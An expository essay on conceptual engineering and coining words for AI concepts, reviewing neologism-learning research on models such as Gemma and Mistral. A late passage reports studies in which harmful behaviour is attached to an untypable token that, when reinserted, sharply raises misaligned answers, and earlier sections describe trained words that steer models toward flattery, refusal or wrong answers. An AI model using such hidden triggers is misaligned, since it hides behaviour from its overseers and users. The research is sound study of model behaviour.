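# Conceptual engineering and the design of words for AI concepts

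## What is conceptual engineering, and why is it applied to AI?

Conceptual engineering is the branch of philosophy concerned with which concepts and words people ought to have, and how to bring them into use. Its practitioners assess existing concepts, revise or replace those they find inadequate, and sometimes create new ones. Most of their work concerns long-standing ideas such as truth, belief, marriage, race and gender. In 2025 a similar project appeared in AI research. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), argues that people and AI systems each have concepts the other lacks, and that researchers should coin words for both kinds.

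The older practice of conceptual analysis tries to describe the concepts people already have. To contrast it with conceptual engineering, Koch, Löhr and Pinder (2023), in *Recent work in the theory of conceptual engineering*, give the example of a philosopher who argues that state-sponsored cyberattacks on central military or civilian targets are always acts of war. A conceptual analyst would take this as a claim about our present concept of war, a realist as a claim about war itself, whatever concept people have of it, and a conceptual engineer as a proposal to count such attacks as war from now on, even if nobody does so today. If most speakers would refuse to call a cyberattack a war, that would be an objection to the claim as the analyst reads it, but not as the engineer does. The engineer would instead have to defend the effects of the new classification, for instance on when a state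 may answer with force.

Many public arguments about words seem to be conceptual engineering, because knowing what the words currently mean would not settle them. Herman Cappelen, in his chapter of Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), imagines an all-knowing god of semantics who announces that "torture", as English speakers use it, does not cover waterboarding. The dispute would almost certainly continue because, on Cappelen's account, the parties were arguing about what the word should cover.

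### Where the idea comes from

Rudolf Carnap gave the practice its first systematic form in the mid-twentieth century. He called it "explication", which means replacing a vague or indeterminate concept with a more exact one for some purpose. His criteria for a good replacement included fruitfulness. Cappelen takes the logician's "if" as an example from Anil Gupta. In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so any conditional with a false first half is true. Ordinary speakers do not use "if" this way. The logician's "if" can still be the right replacement for certain purposes, and the difference from ordinary usage does not by itself count against it.

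*What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (Chalmers, 2020) credits the term "conceptual engineering" to Richard Creath, who applied it to Carnap in 1990. Carnap himself had written of "linguistic engineering" but never used the term "conceptual engineering". Simon Blackburn, who is often credited with the term, used it more broadly in 1999. According to *Introduction to the special issue New Thoughts on Conceptual Engineering* (de Donato-Rodríguez, 2025), he meant philosophical reflection in general, which examines ideas like knowledge and freedom that people normally just use.

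The field's most discussed case then came from social philosophy. Writing in 2000 on race and gender, Sally Haslanger asked what the point of having a concept might be, and which concept, if any, would best serve it, rather than what our existing concept is. She later called such projects "ameliorative". Her proposal defines "woman" by social position. Roughly, a woman is someone whom society systematically subordinates and marks out for this treatment by real or imagined bodily features that it takes as signs of a female role in reproduction. Haslanger wanted to make a form of oppression easier to see and fight. Eklund, in *Conceptual Engineering in Philosophy*, pairs her proposal with Kevin Scharp's work on truth, which has no political aim. Scharp holds that the ordinary concept of truth is inconsistent, as paradoxes like "this sentence is false" reveal, and proposes a pair of concepts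 to replace it in theoretical work, though everyday talk of truth can continue as before.

Cappelen's *Fixing Language* (2018) treated such cases as instances of one activity, the assessment and improvement of "representational devices". The phrase is deliberately loose, because philosophers disagree about what concepts are and whether there are any. The *Review of Fixing Language* in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy* describes the book as the first book-length contribution to the field. Much of the literature since then responds to it, especially to Cappelen's view that people have very little control over what their words mean.

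### Revising a concept and creating one

Cappelen's definition fits the repair of existing concepts. Chalmers thinks it leaves out half the subject, and probably the more exciting half, just as defining bridge engineering as the repair of deficient bridges would leave out building new ones. He therefore separates conceptual re-engineering, which fixes or replaces an old concept, from *de novo* conceptual engineering, which designs a new one.

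Philosophers have created many new concepts. One of Chalmers's examples is "supervenience": one class of properties supervenes on another if duplicating the second always duplicates the first. For example, one might say that a perfect physical copy of a painting must also copy its beauty. Another is Miranda Fricker's "epistemic injustice", which names the wrong people suffer when, for instance, prejudice leads others to disbelieve them. Neither concept was meant to replace an older one. Yet Chalmers finds that many or most of the standard examples in the recent literature are revisions, and some authors define conceptual engineering as revision. Koch and colleagues reserve the term for proposals to revise concepts, and mention only in a footnote a wider sense that includes introducing and eliminating them. The wider sense is the useful one for AI, since coining a word for a concept that people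 do not yet have is mostly a case of creation.

Coining a new word, instead of revising an old one, changes which of the field's standard worries apply. A familiar complaint against revision, which P. F. Strawson made against Carnap, is that it changes the subject. Someone who redefines "truth" and then solves the puzzles about truth has solved different puzzles. Chalmers replies that people who use a new word often are changing the subject, and that the new subject is an interesting one. A new word also has no existing users whose habits pull it back towards an old meaning. But people have to be persuaded to adopt it, and Chalmers, who has tried, says such attempts fail far more often than they succeed.

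Concepts created for AI may also be hard to explain in existing words, a difficulty that Chalmers's examples do not share. Fricker could explain epistemic injustice in words her readers already knew. Eklund makes a similar point about Haslanger's proposal. In one sense everybody already had the concept, since they had the concept of subordination and the other parts and knew how to combine them, but they had never used the combination. A concept found in an AI system may also be an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas, in which case a detailed enough description would convey it. But it may have no description of manageable length. The person who coins a word for it would then be naming something they do not yet grasp. Hewitt and colleagues accept this, writing that being able to refer to a concept does not mean that we understand it.

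### Words, concepts and what fixes a meaning

A word is a sound or a string of letters. It expresses a concept, which Eklund roughly describes as a basic building block of thought. The English word "snow" and the German word "Schnee" express the same concept, while a single word such as "bank" can express two. So a proposal to adopt a concept does not determine which word should express it.

Philosophers also distinguish two senses of a word's "meaning". The *extension* of a word is the set of things it is true of. In an example from *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975), the extension of "rabbit" is the set of all rabbits. Extension cannot be the whole of meaning. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension, but they plainly do not mean the same thing. They differ in *intension*, which many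 philosophers now treat as a function *I* that takes each possible situation *w* and returns the extension *I(w)* the word would have there. The two phrases' intensions return the same set for the actual world but different sets for a possible world in which some animal has a heart but no kidneys.

Anyone who introduces a word by showing examples runs into this distinction. A hundred examples settle how the word applies to those hundred things, but any number of intensions could fit them all and still differ on the next case. Long use doesn't remove the problem. Cappelen points out that the philosophical literature contains hundreds of proposed definitions of "knows" whose intensions are nearly the same and differ only in strange scenarios.

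*Metasemantics* is the study of why words have the meanings they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010), a semantic theory assigns contents to expressions, while a metasemantic theory explains which facts give expressions those contents. For example, it is a semantic fact that the name "Ada" refers to a particular girl. One metasemantic explanation, which follows Saul Kripke's account of names, is that her parents gave her the name and other people picked it up from them.

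Koch (2018), in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*, distinguishes two kinds of metasemantic theory. Internalists hold that a speaker's mental states entirely settle what her words mean, while *semantic externalists* hold that, for at least some words, facts outside her mind help to settle it. Putnam's argument for externalism imagines Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers and seas hold a liquid that looks and tastes like H2O but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, so an Earth speaker and her double could have had exactly the same thoughts about what each called "water". Putnam concludes that her word still applied to H2O and her double's to XYZ.

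Other people can help determine what a word means, as chemistry does in that story. Putnam admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and has the same idea of both. His word "elm" still means elms, because other speakers can tell the difference and he uses the word as they do. This reliance on others is called deference. If externalists are right about it, people can use a word correctly with only a faint idea of what it refers to. This suggests that people can name a concept before they understand it, but also that announcing a definition may not be enough to fix a word's meaning.

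### Language models and their concepts

A language model is a program that continues text. It works with a fixed vocabulary of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, then chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), a follow-up by Hewitt and others, denotes this distribution over the vocabulary by *p(· | x)*, where *x* is the string of earlier tokens.

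The main part of a language model receives a word as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that stands for the token at the input, rather than as letters. If each embedding has *d* numbers and the vocabulary has *V* tokens, the embeddings form a table of *d* rows and *V* columns. To give the model a new word, researchers can add one column and leave everything else unchanged. They then train on examples to find numbers for that column that make the word affect the model's output.

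A *model concept* is a way of grouping or evaluating things that guides a model's behaviour, whether or not people share it. Hewitt and colleagues briefly describe concepts as equivalence classes (sets of things treated alike), evaluations and skills. In one example of an evaluation, they had Gemma, a Google language model, score its own answers, and it often gave refusals to answer some of the lowest scores. Whatever pattern these scores follow is Gemma's concept of a good response, which may not match anyone else's.

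This idea assumes less than Eklund's building blocks of thought, because it requires only that something regular guides what a model does, not that the model thinks. The gloss also groups together items that would have to be named in different ways. A class of chess positions has an extension, just as "rabbit" does, but a skill is something a system can exercise, and it is not clear what a noun for one would be true of.

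### Two sets that overlap

Hewitt and colleagues picture the concepts of machines as a set *M* and those of people as a set *H*. They describe some concepts as shared (*M ∩ H*) and assume, without testing it, that some belong only to people (*H − M*) and some only to machines (*M − H*). *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) builds on the idea that each side has concepts the other does not easily understand, and presents coined words as a bridge between them.

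Hewitt and colleagues illustrate *M − H* with an example from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game surprised experts because top players did not usually play that way, and AlphaGo went on to win the game and the match. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and still have not identified. The move shows that AlphaGo chose differently from a human expert, but not that it relied on a reusable concept, since a calculation about that one position could have led to the same move.

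Chess provides better evidence that a machine can have a concept that people lack. Hewitt and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that were new to human players and general enough to teach. They then taught these concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title of some kind. The study also shows that the border between human and machine concepts can move, because the grandmasters learned concepts that only the machine had before. It is uncertain how far the result applies to language models. In chess, an unfamiliar concept can be judged by whether it helps win games, but most of what people ask of a language model has no such standard.

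Concepts that appear to belong to both sets are harder to classify. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write sentiment with a subscript M, as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. They expect the same of most things that seem to lie in *M ∩ H*. Taken strictly, that would leave the intersection almost empty, so it seems better to treat the similarity between machine and human concepts as a matter of degree.

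Hewitt and colleagues argue that the differences between models and people may have narrowed while machines were approaching human ability, but will probably widen once machines surpass it. One could object that the differences will disappear as models improve, since larger models trained on more human text already write and converse much more like people. But Hewitt and colleagues point out that models still react in ways people cannot follow. For example, changing one meaningless word in a request can drastically alter the answer. Their forecast is plausible for fields where machines outperform everyone, though greater ability does not have to come from unfamiliar concepts, since a system can also win by applying familiar ones faster and with fewer mistakes.

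If some model concepts have no human counterpart, it is unclear what a word for one of them would mean when a person used it. It might mean a pattern inside the model, the behaviour that the pattern produces, or only the coiner's best guess at either. It is also unclear whether anything in the model is stable enough to name, and whether a familiar word with a warning attached would do as well as a new one. Researchers who coin a term can choose its spelling and first examples, but if externalists are right, they may not be able to choose its meaning. Other people will also have views on what the vocabulary for AI should be. A word that works well between one laboratory and one model could still come to mean something quite different in a newspaper or a court.

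## How have researchers given language models new words?

The main technique is *neologism learning*, which adds a word to a language model and trains only that word's embedding. Hewitt and colleagues introduced it in 2025 alongside their argument for coining words, and other groups have since adapted it. Researchers put the new word into requests and train on the answers that should follow, so the word gets its meaning from use and nobody has to define it for the model. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* bases this on the linguist J. R. Firth's view that the contexts in which a word occurs define its meaning.

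### How the training works

Suppose a researcher wants a word that makes a model answer briefly. She adds a token to the model's vocabulary and gives it a starting embedding, usually copied from an unrelated word such as "general". She might write the new word as "~short", but that spelling helps only her, not the model.

She then takes ordinary questions, adds a sentence such as "Give me a ~short answer" to each, and attaches two responses. The preferred response has the property she wants, while the rejected one lacks it and is often what the model would have written anyway. In one published example, the question is whether brain cells can move. The preferred response is two sentences long, and the rejected one is about 500 words.

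Training then looks for the embedding that best fits these preferences:

min over *e* of the average of *L(x, y⁺, y⁻)* over *D*

Here *e* is the new word's embedding and *D* is the set of training examples. Each example has a request *x* containing the new word, a preferred response *y⁺* and a rejected response *y⁻*. The loss *L* gets smaller as the model's probabilities shift towards the preferred response. Training changes only *e*, so the model processes requests without the new word exactly as before.

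Hewitt and colleagues use a loss called APO-up. To write it compactly, let *r(y)* = log *p(y | x)* − log *p₀(y | x)*, where *p* is the model with the current embedding and *p₀* is the model with the starting embedding. So *r(y)* measures how far training has raised the log-probability of a response. The loss is

*L* = −log σ(β[*r(y⁺)* − *r(y⁻)*]) − log σ(β*r(y⁺)*)

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, here 0.2, that controls how soon further gains stop counting. Before training, *r* is zero for every response, so each term equals −log ½ and the loss is about 1.39. The first term shrinks as the preferred response gains on the rejected one. Used alone, it can also shrink when both become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Hewitt and colleagues saw this in early trials, and the model's text degenerated. The second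 term prevents it by rewarding a rise in the probability of the preferred response itself. (Their printed formula has a plus sign where the starting probabilities enter the first term. This must be a slip, since they describe the term in words as a change relative to the start, and *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* prints a minus.)

An older technique, soft prompting, also trains embeddings for a frozen model, but puts them in front of every input. With a new word, the user chooses whether to include it in a sentence and can combine it with other words, such as "not".

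### Length, variety and Gemma's idea of a good answer

Hewitt and colleagues first tried the method on a small, two-billion-parameter Gemma model, using questions from a general collection called LIMA. Two of their three words conveyed human concepts to the model, and the third was meant to convey one of the model's concepts to people.

For the length word, they replaced "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". They used the first attempt by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, as the rejected response. They then told Gemini how many words to add or cut until the length was right, and used the result as the preferred response. With the ordinary word "ensure", Gemma never met the length limits on the test questions. With the new word it did so much more often, though the added text was not always useful. Its tiramisu recipe, for example, reached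 the required length partly through a troubleshooting section that warns against using too little powdered sugar, though the recipe contains no powdered sugar.

The second word was meant to make answers more varied. Gemini wrote a series of different answers to each question, and in each pair the later answer was the preferred one. Hewitt and colleagues then had Gemma guess a whole number from 1 to 9. Without the new word, it nearly always picked 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had, on average, only about a 20% chance of including a given number. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten guesses. With the new word, Gemma came much closer to random guessing, although the training had used general questions, not number games.

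The third word, *good*_M, stands for what Gemma rates as good. The researchers sampled seven answers to each of 50 questions, had Gemma rate them from 1 to 5, and used the highest-rated answer as the preferred response and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. They then asked for answers that were "extremely *good*_M" or "extremely not *good*_M" and had Gemma rate 50 of each. The average ratings were 3.8 and 3.2, respectively. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not *good*_M, Gemma refused, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. This is consistent with the low ratings Gemma tends to give refusals. Gemma combined the new word with "not" even though the training had included no negated requests.

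The gap of 0.6 points is modest, though Gemma's strong tendency to award a 4 limits how large it could be. A more serious weakness is that the experiment did not include the same request with the English word "good". Without that comparison, the scores cannot show that *good*_M captures anything about Gemma's standard that "good" would miss. The ratings themselves reveal more, because Gemma marked down answers that disputed a question's premise, even when they were right to do so. When a user asked why the market wasn't "dropping like a stone" despite bad news, an answer that rejected the premise got a 3 and a vaguer one got a 4. The researchers could see this without any new word, although someone who had only the word could have inferred part of it from the refusal under "not *good*_M".

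### Seven simple concepts and five harder ones

In October 2025, the same three researchers and Oyvind Tafjord tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a newer model with four billion parameters, and trained one word for each of seven concepts. For each word they took 700 LIMA questions and sampled three responses to each, which gave 2,100 training examples, and they tested on 100 other questions. Their measure of success was the share of a gap that the word closed:

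(*x* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*)

where *x* is the score with the new word, *b* is the model's ordinary score and *t* is the score of the training examples. A word that changes nothing gets 0%, and one that matches its training examples gets 100%.

| Concept | Measure | Ordinary Gemma | Training examples | With the new word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | words | 778.0 | 1,511.7 | 1,045.9 | 36% |
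| Short text | words | 787.1 | 90.1 | 54.0 | 105% |
| Single sentence | sentences | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | share of words | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
| Flattery | rating, 1–10 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal | rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
| Wrong answer | rating, 1–10 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The average was 92%, and only the word for long text fell far short. When the researchers used a loss that only trained the embedding to make the preferred responses likely, the average fell to 70%, and the word for frequent use of "like" dropped from 103% to 30%.

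The words also depended on the sentence they were trained in. For five of the concepts, the new words closed 101% of the gap in the original sentence, "Give me a ~concept answer", but only 75% when the request was phrased in other ways and 52% when it contained two new words at once. Training on sixteen sentence patterns, six of them negative, raised the 75% to 96% and the 52% to 76%. A new word therefore needs more varied training to behave like an ordinary adjective.

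The researchers also tested harder concepts, picking five at random from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. These included references to islands, forms of the word "write", and references to payments and salaries. The model had to work the concept into its answer to an unrelated question. For instance, when asked how to get promoted, a model given the new word for islands might describe feeling "surrounded by water with no way to get to the promotion mainland". A Gemini model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three. The islands word scored 1.89, compared with 1.92 for a prompt that described the concept in English and 0.4 for a prompt that left it out. On four of the five concepts, the new word scored about the same as the English description or slightly higher.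 The exception was payments, where the new word scored 1.54 and the description scored 1.72.

### "Lack", and what models report about new words

The most discussed result came from an informal experiment with a word trained on single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word, its response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "no", "absence" and "lack" among the synonyms. The researchers had hoped for something like "concise", and according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, they at first took "lack" for a negative result. But when they used it in the request "Give me a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe included "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat."

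*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* reports that the same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4, even though that model had never been given the new word. The paper calls a term like the one in this request a "machine-only synonym", a word that affects models much as the new word does although people see no connection between the two.

"Lack" closed about 65% of the gap in Gemma, well short of the trained word's 98%. Adding an odd noun doesn't seem to be enough to shorten answers, since "Give me a record answer" left the length at 42.8 sentences. But "text" cut it to 17.7, nearly as far as "lack" did, and "statement", which is easier to connect with a single sentence, cut it to 7.0. The transfer to Gemini is striking, though both models come from Google and may have learned similar associations. It is also uncertain whether "lack"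 is a synonym only for machines, since the researchers relied on their own sense of English and did not test readers. A person asked for a "lack answer" might well guess that something should be missing from it.

The researchers call a model's description of a word it has learned *self-verbalization*. They check these descriptions by *plug-in evaluation*, which means replacing the new word in a request with the description and measuring whether the answers change in the same way. Across the seven concepts, Gemma's most common synonym closed 25% of the gap on average, and the best one closed 39%. The researchers also asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini-2.5-Flash condense the replies into an instruction. These longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap.

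Many of the synonyms seem to come from the existing word whose embedding was copied to create the new one. The new word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "alone", none of which closed more than a few percent of the gap. The new word for short text began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma offered "exact" and "precise" as synonyms. A strange synonym may therefore be left over from the starting word rather than a sign of a strange concept.

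A high plug-in score does not guarantee a correct description either. The long description of the wrong-answer word closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself. But that description was an instruction to reply with randomly chosen words or strings of characters, whereas the training examples were meant to contain factual errors. Both kinds of reply are wrong, and the rating did not distinguish between them.

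### New words against fine-tuning and plain English

Fine-tuning, the usual way to change a model's behaviour, adjusts parameters inside the model. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (December 2025), three researchers at Columbia University compared it with teaching a model new words. They taught Mistral 7B Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters, the words "~short", for answers under 50 words, and "~kidmode", for answers suited to schoolchildren. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples with LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the frozen weights. Teaching each word meant training 4,096 numbers, while each LoRA run trained 3,407,872. One pass through the data took about 50 minutes for "~short" and 80 for the matching LoRA run.

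For short answers, the new word "~short" closed 95.5% of the gap. Fine-tuning scored −16.5% because the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the output limit; judged by its median answer, it closed 86.9%. For child-friendly answers, "~kidmode" closed 69.2% and fine-tuning 60.3%. The researchers used the same settings for both methods and did not look for the best ones for LoRA, the fine-tuning method, so the comparison shows that a new word can compete with fine-tuning at a fraction of the size, but not that it is generally better.

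In their third comparison, which is more relevant to the case for new words, they told the untrained model in English what kind of answer to give. This closed 94.8% of the gap for short answers and 85.7% for child-friendly ones, so plain English did about as well as "~short" and clearly better than "~kidmode". The two new words also combined poorly. When a request contained both, the share of the gap closed for child-friendly answers fell to 23.4%.

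A word learned from definitions gave a similar result. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained an embedding on 20 paragraphs that defined "hallucinations", meaning fluent but unfounded answers, with a new token replacing the word throughout. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 factual questions. Telling the model not to generate the new token cut hallucinated answers from 28.7% to 21.9%, mainly because it declined to answer more often. Telling it to generate the token raised the rate to 31.2%. The embedding had evidently captured something of the concept from text alone, but the English instruction not to generate "hallucinations" worked better, cutting hallucinated answers to 19.1%.

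### Words for new skills

A new word has a clearer advantage when the model lacks a skill altogether. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) first trained a small model on operations over strings of digits, such as sorting or reversing them. They then froze its weights and taught it two more operations, each through a "word" made of 20 trained embeddings. One operation shifted the digits to the right, and the other replaced odd digits with 0 and even ones with 1. The model could use both words in the same request, although the researchers had trained them separately. It performed much better this way than when it saw only worked examples in its prompt.

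Berthon and colleagues also tested whether existing words can work like this. "XOR" names the logical operation that gives 1 when two bits differ, and "XNOR" names the one that gives 1 when they match. Several open models performed XOR better when the prompt named the operation than when it described it. Naming XNOR did not help. "XOR" is about 15 times more frequent in recent books, and Berthon and colleagues infer that a word can prompt a skill only if it appears often enough in a model's training data. That is a reason to train an embedding for a new word rather than just wait for the word to appear in ordinary text.

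Other researchers have trained a word for "and". According to *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026), a token trained to join two behaviours also worked for behaviours and combinations it had not been trained on.

### What kind of word this is

Unlike an ordinary word, a word made by neologism learning exists in only one model, because its embedding works only with the frozen network it was trained for. "Lack" could pass from Gemma to Gemini because it was already an English word, but the trained word behind it could not.

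People can't tell what the word means by looking at it either. They see a label that the researchers chose, such as "~kidmode", and they can't interpret the 4,096 numbers behind it. To find out what the word does, they have to watch how the model's answers change, ask the model, or look up the training examples.

Hewitt and his co-workers set the probability of producing the new word to zero, so their model could read the word but not write it. The Columbia researchers lifted this restriction, but their training never showed the model a response containing the new word. When they asked Mistral to describe "~kidmode" answers, it sometimes produced non-words such as "poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to write "~kidmode".

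Training a model to use a new word, as well as respond to it, takes a different method. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) gave their token a second set of numbers for the model's output, so that the model could write it. They also trained the token on questions about whether an answer showed the property, which of two answers showed more of it, and what the behaviour in an answer was called. In a pilot study, they tested whether the model could use each word to tell which answers had the property. Words trained only on requests of the form "Give me a ~ answer" failed this test in 11 of 12 cases. The original method may therefore produce a word that reliably triggers a behaviour but that the model cannot use to recognise the behaviour elsewhere.

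Even with the fuller training, the models were much better at recognising what the word stood for than at producing the word, and they described it poorly. When asked about a word trained on reckless sports advice, Qwen most often answered "imbalance", with "risky" and "careless" further down the list. Gemma gave "understand" and "lied". OLMo gave "entity" and "object", much as it did for an untrained copy of "thing", the word whose embedding was the starting point. These models had 27 to 32 billion parameters, several times as many as the Gemma model of 2025, so size alone did not make the descriptions reliable.

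Africa and Holmes train a model on harmful examples, each preceded by a token that nobody can type, so that the harmful behaviour becomes attached to the token. They then delete the token before release. On reckless sports and financial advice, this largely stopped users from bringing the behaviour back with ordinary requests. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that, with a related method, putting the special token back into the prompt sharply increased misaligned answers, so a word can evidently control a model's behaviour even if nobody can type it.

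### Concepts that have no name

Nearly all the concepts in these experiments already had an English description, which the researchers usually used to produce the training examples. The flattery examples, for instance, came from a model told to "flatter the user in your answer as much as possible". The results therefore show that an embedding can represent a concept that an English phrase already described. The argument for coining words, however, concerns concepts that have no such phrase.

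The method may work for these concepts as well. Researchers use the description to make the examples but train the embedding on the examples alone, so a concept without a description should be trainable if someone can supply suitable examples. Berthon and colleagues note that such methods can succeed only when the frozen model already has roughly the machinery the task needs. A model concept should meet that condition by definition.

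Examples of a concept are hard to find when nobody can describe it to a model and ask for them. Some other procedure has to sort responses into those that fit the concept and those that don't. For *good*_M, the sorting was based on Gemma's own ratings. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* contains a second case, the closest so far to a concept without a name. The researchers trained the word "likely" for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. This concept can be defined in a sentence, but a person reading two answers has no obvious way to tell which one Gemini assigns the higher probability.

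They trained "likely" together with a word for short answers and one for answers with many numbers. For comparison, they put five examples in the prompt instead of training a word. When asked for a likely answer, Gemma produced one 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with the examples. This is the best evidence that a trained word can convey something that is hard to convey otherwise, especially because the examples worked better than the new word for short answers (92% to 74%).

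Part of the success may be due to brevity, however. Many of the training examples for "likely" were also short, and so were 63% of the model's answers when it was asked for a likely one. The researchers reply that the model was not merely being brief, because only 4% of its answers were short when they asked for one that was both likely and numerical. But only 24% of the answers to that combined request were likely. This is still better than the 11% achieved with examples in the prompt, so the word seems to have captured something besides length, though much less than one would infer from the 67%.

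It is less clear whether a model could explain a concept of this kind. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* leaves open whether self-verbalization works for concepts less closely tied to particular words. The existing results give some reason for doubt, since Gemma's long description of the word for frequent "like" closed only 32% of the gap, even though that concept is very easy to put into English. None of these experiments tested whether a new word could help a person learn an unfamiliar concept. The four chess grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts without new words.

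## Should a model concept get a new word or an old one?

Someone who wants to talk about a model concept can use an ordinary word for it, mark an ordinary word to show that the sense is special, coin a fresh word, or describe the concept at length. The "sentiment neuron", the unit that roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative, lets us compare these options. Suppose a researcher watches the unit while the network reads a film review and sees its value climb in the last paragraph. She could report this in four ways:

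- Sentiment rises at the end.
- *Sentiment*_M rises at the end.
- Brell rises at the end. ("Brell" is an arbitrary new word.)
- The activity of a unit that correlates reasonably well with people's ratings of sentences as positive or negative rises at the end.

The ordinary word is the easiest to read and the most likely to mislead, because readers will assume that the network detects the same thing they would. The long description makes the weakest claim, but it is too cumbersome to repeat throughout a paper. It also describes how to find the concept, not what the concept is.

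### Brevity, combination and bias

Hewitt and colleagues argue for coining words partly for brevity. They say people form new words when a concept would otherwise need a paragraph or a book of explanation each time. Chess players, for example, talk of "forks" and "pins" instead of describing the positions. Short words also combine with others more easily than long descriptions do, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Their other argument is that new words help counter confirmation bias. Researchers want to find human-like ideas in networks, and an unfamiliar label encourages them to assume that a finding is different until they learn otherwise.

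Hewitt and colleagues also consider the rival view that existing words are enough. On this view, researchers should look for ways to translate model concepts into ordinary language, because people often extend their knowledge by combining things they already know into a longer description, and because we can't understand what we can't describe. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but expect some descriptions to be long and cumbersome.

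With this concession, the two sides disagree less than they first appear to. If a description exists, a coined word abbreviates it, and the value of the abbreviation depends on how often people need it. The examples also support using short words more than coining new ones. Chess players reused the ordinary words "fork" and "pin", and "houseboat" joins two old words to name a new kind of thing. Coined words aren't easier to combine with other words either, since *sentiment*_M fits into a sentence as easily as "brell" does. When researchers gave language models new words, a plain English description often worked about as well.

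Only the argument from bias favours an unfamiliar word over a familiar one. Hewitt and colleagues support it with reasoning, not with an experiment on readers. Their word *good*_M was new to the model, but readers see it as "good" with a subscript, so only they bring the associations of "good" to it.

### When the old word is worth keeping

Chalmers calls conceptual engineering *homonymous* when it gives an existing word a new meaning and *heteronymous* when it uses a different word. Adding a prefix counts as heteronymous, though it keeps some continuity with the old word. For example, the philosopher Ned Block used "access consciousness" for one aspect of what people call consciousness, roughly the availability of information for reasoning and action. The subscript in *Sentiment*_M works in the same way.

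Chalmers thinks that, for theoretical purposes, people can say the same things with a new word or an old one, and an ideal reasoner would not care which one they used. But real people have strong associations with words, so the choice has practical effects. An old word already has a role in people's lives and institutions. "Civil union" could cover some of what marriage does for same-sex couples, but it would lack the legal roles and standing that come with the word "marriage".

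Chalmers faced this choice when he and Andy Clark argued that a man named Otto, who keeps his memories in a notebook, has beliefs stored in the notebook. They could have called these states "e-beliefs" and left the meaning of "belief" unchanged. They used "belief" because they thought the wider category plays the most important roles people associate with the word, and that using the word would help others treat the category that way.

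This suggests asking whether the model concept should take over the old word's role. A company that uses the sentiment neuron to sort customer reviews may want that, since it will treat the results as its customers' opinions, but a researcher trying to discover what the neuron responds to does not. The choice matters more with a word like "honesty". If a developer gives that name to a pattern that roughly matches honesty, users may trust the model as they would an honest person, whether or not the pattern justifies it.

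### Does the old word change the subject?

Suppose a customer asks whether a network can recognise sentiment, and the developer defines "sentiment" as whatever one of the network's units tracks, then answers yes. The answer is true but useless, because it answers a different question from the one the customer asked. Strawson made this complaint against Carnap's redefinitions, and it could be made against any proposal to give an old word a new meaning.

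Sawyer, in *The role of concepts in fixing language*, explains the difficulty in terms of extensions. If a word's topic were simply its extension, any revision that changed the extension would also change the topic. Nobody could then revise a word's extension and still offer a better account of the same thing.

In *Fixing Language*, Cappelen replies that topics are coarser than extensions. If two people call a theory interesting but apply different standards, the word has a different extension for each of them, yet we still report that they said the same thing. Similarly, people could keep talking about marriage or belief while the extension of the word shifts.

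Sawyer accepts the example but doubts that it explains enough. The two extensions of "interesting" overlap heavily, and when extensions don't overlap, we usually say that the topic is different. Being tall for a five-year-old and being tall for a professional basketball player are separate topics. Yet a revision can remove all overlap and keep the topic. Scientists once defined atoms as indivisible and now define them as divisible, and although nothing could meet both definitions, the topic is still atoms.

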